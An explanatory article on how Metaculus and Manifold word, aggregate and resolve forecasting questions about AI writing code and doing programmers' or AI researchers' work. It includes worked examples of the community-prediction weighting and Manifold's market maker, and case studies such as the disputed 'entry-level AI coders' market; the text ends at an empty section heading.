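# Forecasting-platform questions on AI doing programming and AI research

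## How forecasting platforms ask and settle questions

Forecasting platforms are websites where members of the public put probabilities on future events and earn a score, or win or lose a stake, once the outcome is known. Since 2016 their users have forecast when AI will write working programs, whether it will take over programmers' jobs, and when it will do the work of AI researchers. The two main sites are Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus, founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, combines its users' probabilities. On Manifold people bet a play currency, and readers take the price as the probability. Kalshi and Polymarket run real-money markets. A Metaculus date and a Manifold percentage are produced in different ways and judged right or wrong by different people, although they look similar when quoted in an argument about AI.

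### The parts of a question

A question has a title, which is usually short and often imprecise, followed by a background section and resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide the answer. Resolving a question means officially settling it under those conditions. Metaculus' *FAQ* compares the criteria to a legal contract and gives them precedence over the background where the two conflict. A hypothetical question titled "When will AI replace programmers?" might have criteria based on a score on a single coding test, so anyone who read only the title would forecast the wrong thing.

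Each question also has an open date, when forecasting starts, a close date, when it stops, and a resolution date, when the author expects the answer. On Metaculus, the resolution date is not binding. The site strongly discourages changes to the wording once a question is open, because an edit would alter the meaning of existing forecasts. So somebody who picked a test for AI programmers in 2018 had to guess which tests would still be meaningful by the time a system passed them.

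The answer to a question can be yes or no, a number, or a date. Many date questions have an open upper end, so a forecaster can put, say, 20% on "later than the last date shown", which includes never. Some stock phrases have fixed meanings. "Before 2030" means before midnight UTC on 1 January 2030. A "credible source" is a journalistic or academic article, or information from a body with specific knowledge of the matter, as long as nobody seriously disputes it. An AI company's announcement about its own system would arguably qualify, at least until a competent outsider challenged it.

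### Resolution and annulment

Only Metaculus's administrators can resolve its questions. They follow a question's literal text where they can. If a data source disappears, they look for an equivalent. If they find they got an answer wrong, they can resolve the question again. For questions that might rank in the top 1% by impact, Metaculus sometimes names a Resolution Council, one or more people with the authority to decide the answer.

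On Manifold, the person who wrote the question usually settles it, so bettors are partly forecasting how that person will interpret the evidence, perhaps years later. Kalshi and Polymarket publish rules for each market that define what counts as a Yes.

Metaculus has two labels for questions that close without an answer, and forecasts on these questions earn no score. "Ambiguous" covers cases where nobody can establish what happened. One such question was whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv in 2022. Some clearly did, probably more than 100, but there was no solid evidence of the count. "Annulled" covers cases where the facts are clear but the question is flawed. The site's example is "When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?", whose author had not defined ignition, a term that researchers use in several senses. Before April 2023, Metaculus used "Ambiguous" for both kinds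 of case. Manifold's equivalent is to resolve the question as N/A, which reverses the bets.

Metaculus's rules call for annulling a yes-or-no question unless it has a clear way to resolve as No as well as Yes. Metaculus annulled a question on whether any prediction market would lose its users $1 million or more before 2023, because a news report could have established a Yes, but establishing a No would have taken an absurd amount of research. Under the rules, administrators should annul such a question even if a qualifying event occurs. Otherwise, experienced forecasters would learn that these questions either resolve as Yes or get annulled, and would raise their probabilities. The question "Has any AI system anywhere done this?" has the same problem, because a company may have an unreleased system that nobody outside has seen.

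*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, and that about 30% of its yes-or-no questions end in Yes. Those figures cover all topics. Metaculus warns that criteria are harder to write for questions about the more distant future, so the annulment rate for long-range AI questions is probably higher.

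### How Metaculus makes one number out of many forecasts

On a yes-or-no question, each forecaster enters a probability, and Metaculus combines these into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. On a date question, each forecaster uses sliders to draw a probability curve over the possible dates, and Metaculus blends the curves. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024), a study of Metaculus forecasts, writes the blend as a weighted sum, f = π₁f₁ + π₂f₂ + … , where each f is one person's curve and each π is that person's weight. The median and quartiles come from the blended curve.

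Metaculus gives more weight to newer forecasts. It keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest (n = 1) to newest, and weights each in proportion to e^√n.

In an invented example, three people forecast when an AI system will first pass some programming test. Ana forecast in spring, Ben in summer and Chloe yesterday. The formula weights their forecasts in the ratio 2.72 to 4.11 to 5.65, or 22%, 33% and 45%. The table gives each forecaster's probability that an AI system will have passed the test by the end of a given year.

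| | Weight | By end of 2028 | By end of 2031 | By end of 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 22% | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Ben | 33% | 15% | 40% | 70% |
| Chloe | 45% | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| Blend | | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The middle column is 0.22 × 25 + 0.33 × 40 + 0.45 × 70, or about 50. The community median is therefore the end of 2031, meaning the blended curve gives even odds that the event will have happened by then. The median is a poor guess at the exact year because the middle half of the forecast spans ten years, from the end of 2028 (the 25th percentile) to the end of 2038 (the 75th). A quarter of the probability falls earlier, and a quarter falls later or on the event never happening. With equal weights, Chloe's recent, optimistic forecast would count for less, so the blend would reach only 45% by the end of 2031 and the median would fall a year or two later.

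A wide middle half can mean that everyone is unsure, or that two fairly confident camps disagree. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, a collection of forecasts about US jobs, acknowledges that the median alone cannot distinguish these cases.

On a question with 400 forecasters, the formula gives the newest 26 forecasts about half the total weight, so a few dozen people reacting to a product launch can shift the median even if hundreds of older forecasts stay the same.

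The combined forecast also changes when individual forecasts are withdrawn. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster reaffirms it. On a question open for twenty years, that happens after two years. In the site's example, which leaves out the weighting, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the median drops to 50%, even though the other two haven't changed their forecasts.

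### How a Manifold price forms

Manifold's traders buy shares in an answer. A YES share pays 1 mana, the site's currency, if the question resolves Yes, and nothing otherwise; a NO share does the reverse. If a YES share costs 0.35 mana, traders read that price as a 35% chance of Yes.

A trader doesn't have to wait for somebody to take the other side. Each market has an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of both kinds of share and trades with anyone. In the simplest version it keeps the product of the two holdings constant. With y YES shares and n NO shares in the pool:

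y × n = k, and price of YES = n / (y + n)

Suppose the pool holds 100 of each. Then k is 10,000 and the price is 100/200, or 50%. Someone bets 50 mana on YES.

1. The program turns the 50 mana into 50 YES and 50 NO shares, which it can always do because one of each together pays exactly 1. The pool now holds 150 and 150.
2. The product has risen to 22,500. To bring it back to 10,000 the program hands YES shares to the trader. With 150 NO shares in the pool, 10,000/150 = 66.7 YES shares must stay, and the trader gets the other 83.3.
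3. The new price is 150 / (66.7 + 150), or 69.2%.

The trader has paid an average of 0.60 mana a share, and will make 33.3 mana if the answer is Yes and lose 50 if it is No. *Maniswap*, Manifold's description of its market maker, gives the same two formulas and a smaller example. In that example, the pool starts with 3 YES and 2 NO shares, a bet of 1 buys 2 YES shares, and the price rises from 40% to 60%.

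One unit of currency moved that price by twenty points because the pool was tiny. With 1,000 shares of each kind in the pool, the 50-mana bet from the first example would move the price only from 50% to 52.4%. It is therefore worth checking how much mana is in a Manifold market's pool before quoting its percentage.

The plain product applies to markets that open at 50%. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* gives a more general rule for yes-or-no markets created after 15 March 2022: the program keeps the weighted geometric mean yᵖ × n¹⁻ᵖ constant, where p is the opening probability the creator chose. The price becomes pn / (pn + (1 − p)y), which reduces to the formula above when p = 0.5. A user's post on the site, *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), says that yes-or-no markets still used this system in October 2025 and that the program adjusts p when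 somebody adds to the pool.

The price can be read as a probability because traders expect to profit by moving it toward their own estimates. Someone who thinks the true chance is 65% expects a profit on every share bought below that price and a loss on every share bought above it, so they should stop buying at 65%.

### What forecasters stand to gain

Forecasters don't stake money on Metaculus. They compete for leaderboard places, medals and tournament prizes, and the site pays a small group with strong records, its Pro Forecasters, to forecast and explain their reasoning. Scoring starts from the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and forecasters get the best expected score by entering the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of someone who believes a Yes is 80% likely. Entering 80% scores +68 if the answer is Yes and −132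 if it is No, an average of +28 given that person's belief. Entering 90% scores +85 or −232, an average of +21.

The score also averages over the whole period a question was due to stay open. If the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. Metaculus needs this rule to give forecasters an incentive to report what they really believe, but on a question due to run for decades, a forecaster who correctly expected AI to reach the milestone early can get a small score.

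Forecasters earn mana on Manifold and real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. According to Manifold's guide for new users (Manifold, 2022), mana was play money that users could not convert to cash but could have the site donate to charity at 100 mana to the dollar.

Markets let people back a strong view with a larger bet, but Metaculus does not. The online essay *Metaculus and medians* quotes a critic who considers this a serious flaw because somebody bluffing counts as much as an expert. The argument for the median is that a single forecast can't move it far, however extreme. On Manifold, a confident trader with enough mana can move the price a long way, and it stays there until somebody bets against them.

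### From a short program to a researcher's whole job

The questions on AI and programming range from small tasks to entire occupations, and the evidence that could settle them depends on their scope.

The simplest task in these questions is for an AI system to write a short program from a person's description, and the code either works or fails. One public demonstration can resolve such a question if the criteria specify how long the program must be and how much human help the system may have, but it doesn't show how often the system fails.

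A programmer's whole job is much harder to define. It includes finding out what a client wants, changing code that other people wrote, and repairing faults months later. No single test covers all that, so question writers tend to rely on a person's judgement or on job counts. Judgement can cover the whole job, but the result depends on who is judging. Job counts come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports employment for 830 occupations every year. They are public and hard to dispute, but they measure employment rather than what AI can do. Cheaper software might lead firms to order more of it and keep their programmers. Firms can also be slow to react. One forecaster quoted on Metaculus's jobs hub gives the example of photographic process workers, whose numbers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though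 their trade's technology was more or less obsolete. Recessions also affect the counts, and Metaculus accepts that it cannot attribute its employment forecasts to AI alone. Occupation labels can change too, so the hub's criteria tie its questions to the 2025 list of occupations.

Questions about whether AI can do an AI researcher's whole job are among the hardest to settle. Researchers choose what to study, design and run experiments, and interpret the results, and it can take months to learn whether an idea was any good. Much of this work happens inside companies, on unreleased systems. Outsiders can check parts of it, such as a published paper or a result they can reproduce. To judge the whole job, they need either an expert willing to rule on it or the companies' own accounts of how much research their systems do, and the companies have a stake in making those accounts sound impressive.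 Headcounts would help little, because a laboratory could keep every researcher on the payroll while its AI systems ran most of the experiments.

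## Metaculus questions on AI writing working programs

A working program or a score on a coding test could settle several Metaculus questions about AI. The oldest opened in December 2016 and resolved to a date that its forecasters had thought unlikely. Later questions added requirements that the code be reliable, run to tens of thousands of lines, contain no bugs, or build AI systems itself. These requirements brought the questions closer to what people want to know about AI, but made it harder to tell when a system had met the criteria.

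### Programs that write programs

Metaculus' *When will programs write programs for us?* opened on 31 December 2016. *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) had just shown that neural networks could help solve simple problems in the style of programming competitions. A DeepCoder user supplied inputs with the right outputs, such as the list 3, 1, 2 paired with 1, 2, 3, rather than a description of the program in words. The network predicted properties that the program probably had, such as whether it sorted anything, and a search procedure used those predictions to look for a program that fitted the examples. Older methods of automatic programming relied on the same kind of examples or on logical constraints, which take some skill to write.

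Forecasting ran for three years, until 1 January 2020, and 170 people took part. Their final median forecast was 16 November 2026, with an interquartile range of 27 March 2023 to July 2032. Metaculus resolved the question to 7 July 2021, more than five years before the median and about twenty months before the lower quartile.

On the same day, Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI released *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced the Codex system. Codex is therefore probably the reason for the answer, although the matching date is the only evidence. GitHub had announced Copilot, a programming assistant built on Codex, eight days earlier, on 29 June. An administrator looking for the first public sign of the technology would have chosen that date, so the later one suggests that Metaculus relied on the paper and its measured results.

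OpenAI made Codex by taking GPT-3, a language model trained on books, Wikipedia and other web text, and training it further on more than 100 gigabytes of code from GitHub. According to a news story reposted by Portside, users could describe in everyday language what they wanted the code to do, such as count the vowels in a string. Chen and colleagues tried Codex on 164 short Python problems and ran tests on each answer. It solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had a hundred attempts at each and only one had to pass.

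If Metaculus resolved the question because of Codex, it relied on a system that usually failed on its first try. That is defensible, since the question asked when programs will write programs and Codex did write some. But the resolution date would be a poor estimate of when people could stop checking the code.

The forecast was less bad than the five-year gap suggests. The forecasters had put a quarter of their probability on dates before late March 2023, so a single early result is weak evidence that they were too cautious. Forecasting also stopped about five months before OpenAI published GPT-3, so nobody could update on it. Metaculus gave the community prediction a baseline score of 9.3, where a flat curve across the whole range of dates would score 0. Its peer score, which compares it with the individual forecasters, was 31.4, so the combined forecast did clearly better than its average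 contributor.

### Turning written rules into code

Codex users had to check for themselves whether its code worked. Anthony's question, *Reliable automatic coding of described rules by 2030?*, includes reliability in the forecast. Its tags include the card games Hearthstone and Magic: The Gathering and the programming languages Java and Python, so card rules are probably the main example. A card might have the rule "Whenever one of your creatures dies, draw a card." A computer version of the game needs code that does exactly this, including when two creatures die at once or another card forbids drawing. Card games are a good test of this because the descriptions are short, there are thousands of them, and players notice when one is coded incorrectly.

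The community prediction was 63%, from 108 forecasters. By October 2024 the question had closed to new forecasts and was waiting for resolution, with more than five years left before its deadline. The 63% therefore reflects what forecasters believed when the question closed.

In the same October 2024 copy, Metaculus listed a 90% probability that AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030. Together, the two forecasts imply that AI is much more likely to write a long bug-free program than to translate short written rules into code. Hardly anyone can have believed that. More likely, one forecast had stopped changing while the other was still being updated in response to news, though differences between the two questions' criteria may also contribute.

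### Fifty thousand lines

In June 2023, LordNPython (2023) opened the Metaculus question *When will a free and public AI be able to write working…*. It focused on program length rather than reliability, with a minimum of 50,000 lines. The question could have stayed open until 2050, but Metaculus annulled it on 25 June 2024. By then 38 people had forecast on it, with a median of 28 July 2026.

It is unclear why Metaculus annulled it, but the title contains several terms that could have caused trouble:

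- **"Working"** is a matter of degree in a program of that size. Commercial software with known faults works well enough for people to pay for it.
- **"50k or more lines"** is easy to reach by padding. An AI could copy one function thousands of times with small changes, or write out long tables of data as code.
- **"Free and public"** might cover a chatbot with a daily limit on free messages, or a model that anyone can download but that needs expensive hardware to run.

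Manifold's *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able…* (2024), which concerned a "sophisticated" program of 2,000 lines, defined "widely available" by price. A model qualified only if the market's creator could access it through a free trial, or through a subscription or API call costing no more than $50. The creator also listed models that qualified on 28 December 2024, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and others that didn't, including the more expensive o1-pro and OpenAI's o3.

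The Manifold market stood at 12% in December 2025, though Metaculus forecasters had expected a program 25 times as long by the following July. Some of that gap may come from the different forecasters and dates. But line count is a poor measure of difficulty unless the criteria also specify what the program has to do. Manifold's "sophisticated" is a much stricter requirement than Metaculus's "working", and the Manifold market's creator set detailed test conditions for it.

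### Ten thousand lines without a bug

The Metaculus question on 10,000 lines requires AI to write programs of that length reliably and without bugs. Its probability rose from 90% in October 2024 to 95% in late 2025, when Metaculus listed the question, with 237 forecasters, beside LordNPython's.

Its wording almost certainly goes back to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of claims about AI. In an open letter to Elon Musk, Marcus listed five things that he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* reproduces the fourth, and the Metaculus title repeats nine consecutive words of it: "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines". Marcus attached two conditions that are missing from the Metaculus title. The AI has to work from a description in ordinary language or from conversation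 with someone who isn't an expert, and joining up code from existing libraries doesn't count. (A library is a stock of ready-made code for other programs to use.)

The creator of the Manifold market loosened several of these terms. They called "bug-free" untestable and replaced it with a comparison between the AI's code and a human's. They also admitted that they would rely on their own impression to weigh many small bugs against a few serious ones.

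| | Metaculus title | Marcus's test | Manifold market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | More than 10,000 lines | More than 10,000 lines | At least 10,000 lines |
| Starting point | Not in the title | Ordinary language, or talk with a non-expert | Ordinary language, with follow-up questions allowed |
| Bugs | None | None | No more than in a human's version |
| Existing libraries | Not in the title | Joining them up doesn't count | Allowed at the rate human programmers use them |
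| Deadline | Before 2030 | 2029 | End of 2029 |

The market's creator would also accept a system that can handle typical projects, such as a website or a standard machine-learning pipeline, but can't write highly secure code. Their intended benchmark was the median programmer at a large technology company. An undated copy shows a probability of 80%, lower than the Metaculus figure even though the Manifold terms are easier to meet than Marcus's.

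In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, reported an AI-made port of 535,496 lines, more than fifty times the length in the Metaculus title. A port is a program rewritten for another programming language or another kind of computer. This one provides a real case for testing the question's wording.

The port would probably not satisfy a strict administrator. "Reliably" implies a success rate over many attempts, and Sumner's report covers one project. "Bug-free" is even harder to meet, because passing tests can't show that a program has no bugs, and a program of half a million lines almost certainly has some. Whether the port counts as code that AI can "construct" is less clear. The title doesn't rule out starting from an existing program, so on a generous reading a port qualifies. The port would fail Marcus's own version, because the AI had a complete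 working program to copy and because Sumner is an expert. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, bought Bun in December 2025, so an outside check would be worth more than Sumner's account.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a better-controlled test called MirrorCode. This benchmark requires an AI model to recreate an existing program without seeing the original code or using the internet. Epoch then runs the new program through tests the model has never seen, so the model can't pass by memorising the expected outputs. Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch believes a human engineer without AI would need months for the hardest tasks in the benchmark.

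This addresses some of the weaknesses in Sumner's case, since Epoch set the test and hid the answers. It still doesn't meet the wording in the title. The original program is 16,000 lines long, but a new version that does the same things could be shorter. Hidden tests catch more bugs than visible ones, but not all. And the AI was trying to reproduce an existing program's behaviour, whereas a non-expert client would have given it a vague description of what they wanted.

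Ports and recreations are easier to check than ordinary software projects, because anyone can run the old program and the new one on the same input and compare the results. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that AI has become far better at this sort of work ("SWE" is software engineering). It forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on some tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided the results are easy to check and the work doesn't require many new ideas.

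For these reasons, 95% is hard to defend as a forecast about literally bug-free code. It makes more sense if most forecasters expect the administrators to apply a practical standard, similar to the Manifold creator's comparison with human programmers. AI may already be close to meeting that standard, and more than three years remain before the deadline.

### Programs that program AI systems

The most popular question in this group is *When will AIs program programs that can program AIs?*, with 626 forecasters in late 2025. The median forecast at that time was 4 April 2028, and the interquartile range ran from 22 March 2026 to February 2033.

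The question resolves on the date when an AI system exists that "could (if it chose to!)" build, at a user's request, "a general-purpose programming system" that can itself "write from scratch a deep-learning system" that can transcribe human speech. According to the background section, the question matters because an AI competent enough to design a system that designs other systems could presumably also design a better version of itself. That version could do the same again, and AI might improve very quickly.

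On 7 January 2026 a commenter called fergusq attacked this reasoning on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where people often argue from Metaculus forecasts. The comment appeared under Greg_Colbourn's *AI Risk timelines* (2026), a post that used forecasts of general AI to argue for an urgent halt to its development. The objection starts at the end of the chain and works backwards:

1. Building a speech recogniser is routine. Recordings with transcripts are available for download, a standard training script takes fewer than a hundred lines, and any modern coding model can write one.
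2. The AI can produce the programming system in much the same way, by training a standard model on standard collections of text and code. This takes an enormous amount of computing power, but the criteria don't limit how much the AI may use.
3. The result would be a mediocre speech recogniser with a well-known design. Nobody would have learned anything about how to make better AI.

Fergusq noted that some users in the Metaculus comments already thought AI had met the condition. Others must be reading it differently, perhaps taking "from scratch" to mean that the AI has to invent a new kind of neural network, which would fit the concern about self-improvement in the background section. Fergusq concluded that forecasters are answering different questions, so their combined forecast "doesn't really forecast anything".

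The claim about the speech recogniser holds up well. Programs that train neural networks are short because the network stores what it learns in its numerical weights, not in the code. The researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote a small version of GPT in under 300 lines. Even if "from scratch" rules out ready-made libraries, a programmer can write a basic image-recognition network and its training procedure in a few hundred lines. The criterion, as fergusq quotes it, also sets no minimum accuracy, so a recogniser that gets many words wrong might still count as "capable of transcribing".

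The argument about the programming system is weaker. A small model trained on public code can complete a line or two. Producing one that writes a whole working speech recogniser on request takes far more data and a lot of trial and error, and fergusq didn't cite an AI that had done this from start to finish. But the wording supports the objection, because it only requires the AI to be *able* to comply, so nobody needs to pay for the training run. "From scratch" also applies to the speech recogniser, not to the programming system, so an AI could perhaps download an existing coding model, put a simple interface around it and present the result as the system it had built. Metaculus's administrators would have to decide whether packaging an existing model counted as building a system.

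The objection is strongest on what a Yes would mean for AI research. Following a known design is a different skill from finding a better one, and fergusq pointed out that any coding model can write a new network design that runs but performs badly. The analysis by Redwood Research supports the distinction. Its author thinks AI excels at projects that are easy to score, and a speech recogniser is one, since anyone can easily test it against recordings with known transcripts. Yet the same author put the chance of AI fully automating AI research and development by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%. It is therefore consistent to expect the Metaculus question to resolve soon and human researchers to be needed for years.

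Fergusq goes too far in dismissing the forecast altogether. It is at least a forecast of when the administrators will accept that some system meets the criterion, and forecasters who disagree about the wording can put probability on both readings. But it can't support the background section's inference from a system that passes to an AI that improves itself.

Nobody had replied to the objection by July 2026. Earlier on the same day as the objection, Greg_Colbourn had responded to a similar complaint about Metaculus's general-AI questions, that a company could train one model on each of the required tests without making it any more general. He accepted the point but said that no one seemed to be doing it. The same reply would work here, but it creates a problem for the question. Using a bad programming system to build a bad speech recogniser is useless, so AI companies have little reason to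 demonstrate it, and the ability could exist long before anyone produced evidence that would satisfy an administrator.

### Competent programmers, reduced to a test score

A test score avoids most of these arguments but measures something narrower. Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level…* (2021) opened on 18 June 2021, less than three weeks before the date to which Metaculus resolved the first question. One of its web addresses contains the broader phrase "competent programmers", while another refers only to competitive programming. The title is about solving more than 80% of a set of coding problems on the first try.

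The wording resembles that of APPS, a collection of programming problems sorted into introductory, interview and competition levels. These problems state exactly what the program must do and come with tests that check the answer, so a score on them doesn't measure most of a programmer's job.

The forecast hardly moved in the nine months covered by the table.

| Copy | Forecasters | Median | Middle half |
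|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | – | 27 April 2027 | – |
| February 2025 | 138 | 18 March 2027 | 25 June 2025 to 3 February 2030 |
| Early July 2025 | 139 | 8 April 2027 | 31 July 2025 to 7 November 2029 |
| Later in July 2025 | 140 | 5 April 2027 | 21 July 2025 to 12 November 2029 |

Only two people joined between February and July 2025, so the steady median may reflect a lack of attention more than a settled opinion. By July the lower quartile was within weeks of the date of the copy, so forecasters gave about a 25% chance that AI had already reached 80% or was about to. A question that depends on one benchmark can stay in this state if developers move on to harder tests and nobody runs the newest models on the old one, because there is then no score to resolve it. This question could remain open for a long time, since it doesn't close until 2081.

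*Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024) concerns a website that runs timed programming contests and ranks the entrants. The short deadline and public rankings made the result clearer. The question drew 489 forecasters, partly because it was part of a prediction contest, and their final probability was 1%. Metaculus resolved it as No on 5 January 2025, five days after it closed.

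## Questions on whether AI can do a programmer's job

An AI system could win every Codeforces contest and still be unable to maintain a company's billing software, so several Manifold markets let their creators decide how the question resolves. Manifold has acknowledged that a creator can be dishonest, and that traders can disagree with a ruling and have no recourse. In the markets about programmers, the problem has mostly been traders disagreeing with rulings.

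### The entry-level coder

The best-documented case is Manifold's *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?*, which attracted 146 traders. Its creator, vluzko, resolved it as No on 6 January 2026, after nearly four years. For a Yes, an AI had to accept a task in ordinary language, such as an email, a specification or an entry on an issue tracker (a team's shared list of faults and requests). It then had to complete what vluzko called the full "just out of undergrad" coding loop:

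1. Create a branch or fork, a separate copy of the code where changes can't disturb anyone else's work.
2. Edit the code.
3. Write tests for the changes.
4. Submit a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes into the main version after colleagues have reviewed them.
5. Go back and forth with managers about testing and requirements.

Anyone with access to the project's records can check the first four steps. The fifth is harder to judge, because a manager's first description of a task is often incomplete, and a good junior programmer notices the gaps. One trader, who bet 2,500 mana on No, called it "a deceptively high bar".

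The criteria set no standard for how well the AI had to do any of this, and vluzko answered traders' questions in the comments. By spring 2023 vluzko had agreed that several models working together could count. Over the following year a trader called Thomas42 pointed out that somebody could probably build a bad version already, and asked how good it had to be. Vluzko replied that it had to do as well as an entry-level coder, and that the simplest way to reach a Yes would be for tech companies to start using AI for entry-level work. Another trader found this vague, since companies might use AI for the whole loop in a way that helped their programmers without replacing any of them.

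In March 2025 a trader called IsaacKing said that existing AI could already do the loop, just not very well. Vluzko answered that existing AI could not replace entry-level coders. Manifold adds AI-written summaries of such replies to the criteria, and this summary wrongly turned a remark about the AI of March 2025 into a rule that no "current generation models available at the time of resolution" could count as fully replacing entry-level coders. Taken literally, that rule makes a Yes impossible, because any qualifying AI would be available at the time of resolution. Traders evidently didn't take it literally, since the price a month later was well above 50%.

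| Copy | Price | Traders |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, 4 April 2025 | 60% | 127 |
| Manifold, 7 April 2025 | 72% | 128 |
| Manifold, 12 July 2025 | 67% | 128 |
| Manifold, 14 December 2025 | 25% | 145 |

The spring prices fit what some company heads were claiming. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and its competitors would "probably in 2025" have an AI that could do a mid-level engineer's job (Fortune, 2025).

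The later fall partly reflects the approaching deadline, but one trader may also have caused much of it. The 2,500-mana bet on No came between the July and December copies and made up roughly a quarter of the mana traded in that period. The market's pool held about 1,200 mana in May 2026. If the pool was the same size at the time of the bet, the simple constant-product formula implies that the bet would have pushed a price of 67% down to about 11%, unless other traders bought Yes in response.

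### The argument over the No

Vluzko explained that a Yes felt "incredibly close", but that it wasn't useful to give Claude Code as much work as a junior developer would get and then just review the result. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which lets a Claude model read and edit files, run commands and test its own changes.

A trader called AdamK thought the ruling was wrong and that vluzko should have allowed a discussion first. He argued that the written criteria described a loop of tasks and didn't mention whether vluzko would find the AI useful. He considered "just out of undergrad" a modest standard and thought the best AI setups were no worse than the median new graduate. He had also asked research tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the question should be resolved. All three gave answers in favour of Yes for Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code with connections to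 the right outside tools, although Google's answer was less certain.

Vluzko replied that the standard was being indifferent between an AI and a new entry-level coder, and that AdamK could have asked about it at any time in almost four years. Vluzko also saw little point in a discussion when the market price agreed with the ruling.

The last of these arguments is weak. Vluzko had been telling traders since March that AI wasn't good enough, so a low price is partly a forecast of vluzko's opinion and can't independently support it. The AI rulings are also weak evidence, because AdamK wrote the prompt. But AdamK has a good case based on the text of the criteria. By the end of 2025, an agent such as Claude Code could take a written description, edit the code on a separate branch, test it, open a pull request, and revise the work in response to comments.

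The evidence on whether it did this as well as a junior programmer was mostly anecdotal. IsaacKing had spent more than $200 trying and failing to get Claude to complete a project that, he said, anyone he'd want to hire could do easily. AdamK questioned the comparison, asking how many American computer-science graduates of 2019 who had found programming jobs could have met the same specification in under 80 hours, with as much feedback as Claude got. He called 80% "a very, very generous upper bound". Neither could settle the question, because nobody had tried the project on a group of junior programmers.

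Other users were more impressed. A journalist wrote in Platformer's *The project that turned me into a Claude Code believer* that he had built a new personal website with Claude Code and felt terrible for people who build websites professionally. He disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. Building a personal website is easier than changing a company's existing software, and there is no manager to satisfy. Two days after vluzko's ruling, the developer Simon Willison predicted in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that within a year it would be undeniable that language models write good code. He thought it would take six years for typing code by hand to become as obsolete as punch cards.

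The No resolution is defensible, because vluzko had set the standard of "as well as an entry-level coder" long before the deadline, and a system whose work needs more than a review doesn't clearly meet it. But vluzko had set that standard in a comment, so a trader who relied on the criteria alone would have had good reason to buy Yes and would have lost.

The hiring evidence that vluzko once suggested might not have helped. In February 2026 Willison (2026) quoted an account of a retreat organised by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, whose participants disagreed that AI removes the need for junior developers. They thought juniors had become more profitable than ever, because AI tools shorten the early period when a new hire costs more than they contribute. Companies that believe this will keep hiring juniors even if an AI could do all of a junior's current tasks.

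### Better than every living programmer

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might overtake people. One of its charts gives AI a coding score of 2.1 in January 2027. The creator of the Manifold question *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* took this to mean that AI would be better at coding than anyone alive by then.

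Under the original criteria, the market resolves as Yes on 1 February 2027 if AI can do every economically valuable coding task that a person can. A single counterexample is enough for a No, whether from a repeatable demonstration or from any legitimate benchmark that AI hasn't saturated and that contains a task a person can complete independently. The creator gave SWE-bench, a set of real faults from open-source software, as an example of such a benchmark.

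That was already a strict test, but it covered only coding tasks. A trader called Siebe objected that being superhuman at coding takes more than doing well on individual tasks, because a programmer also has to decide what to work on first. The creator agreed and pointed out that *AI 2027* compares its AI agents with professional developers. Under a clarification added on 12 April 2025, the question resolves Yes only if an AI agent can completely replace any human developer in all their technical work, including designing a system's architecture, monitoring it and repairing faults while customers are using it. Only technical work specific to AI research is exempt. Siebe agreed with the decision but told the creator that the original criteria had implied something different.

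The 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals show how far apart the two standards are. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and beat every human finalist. A year earlier, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak had narrowly beaten an OpenAI model in the other division, where entrants seek the best solution they can find to an open-ended problem. The 2026 result would be strong evidence for Yes in a market on contest skill, but it is almost no evidence on whether an AI could take over from the engineer who keeps a bank's payment system running. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* concluded that human programmers aren't obsolete yet.

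Manifold's price was 32% on 1 July 2025 and 40% by 2 August. These figures are rough, since at one point a bet of 10 mana was enough to move the price from 39% to 45%. By 6 December the price was 16%, after falling ten points in a day, according to a list of related markets on Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #9*. The latest price, 8% with 54 traders, comes from an 11 June 2026 copy of *Richard Branman*, a page about the market's creator on Accrue, a site that tracks prediction markets.

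Even 8% looks too high, because the market resolves No if even one developer can do one task better than AI. But traders have little reason to correct it. Someone who bought No shares at 0.92 mana in June 2026 would make less than 9% and wait until February 2027 for the payout, when they could earn more by using the mana elsewhere.

### Everything taught by a computer-science degree

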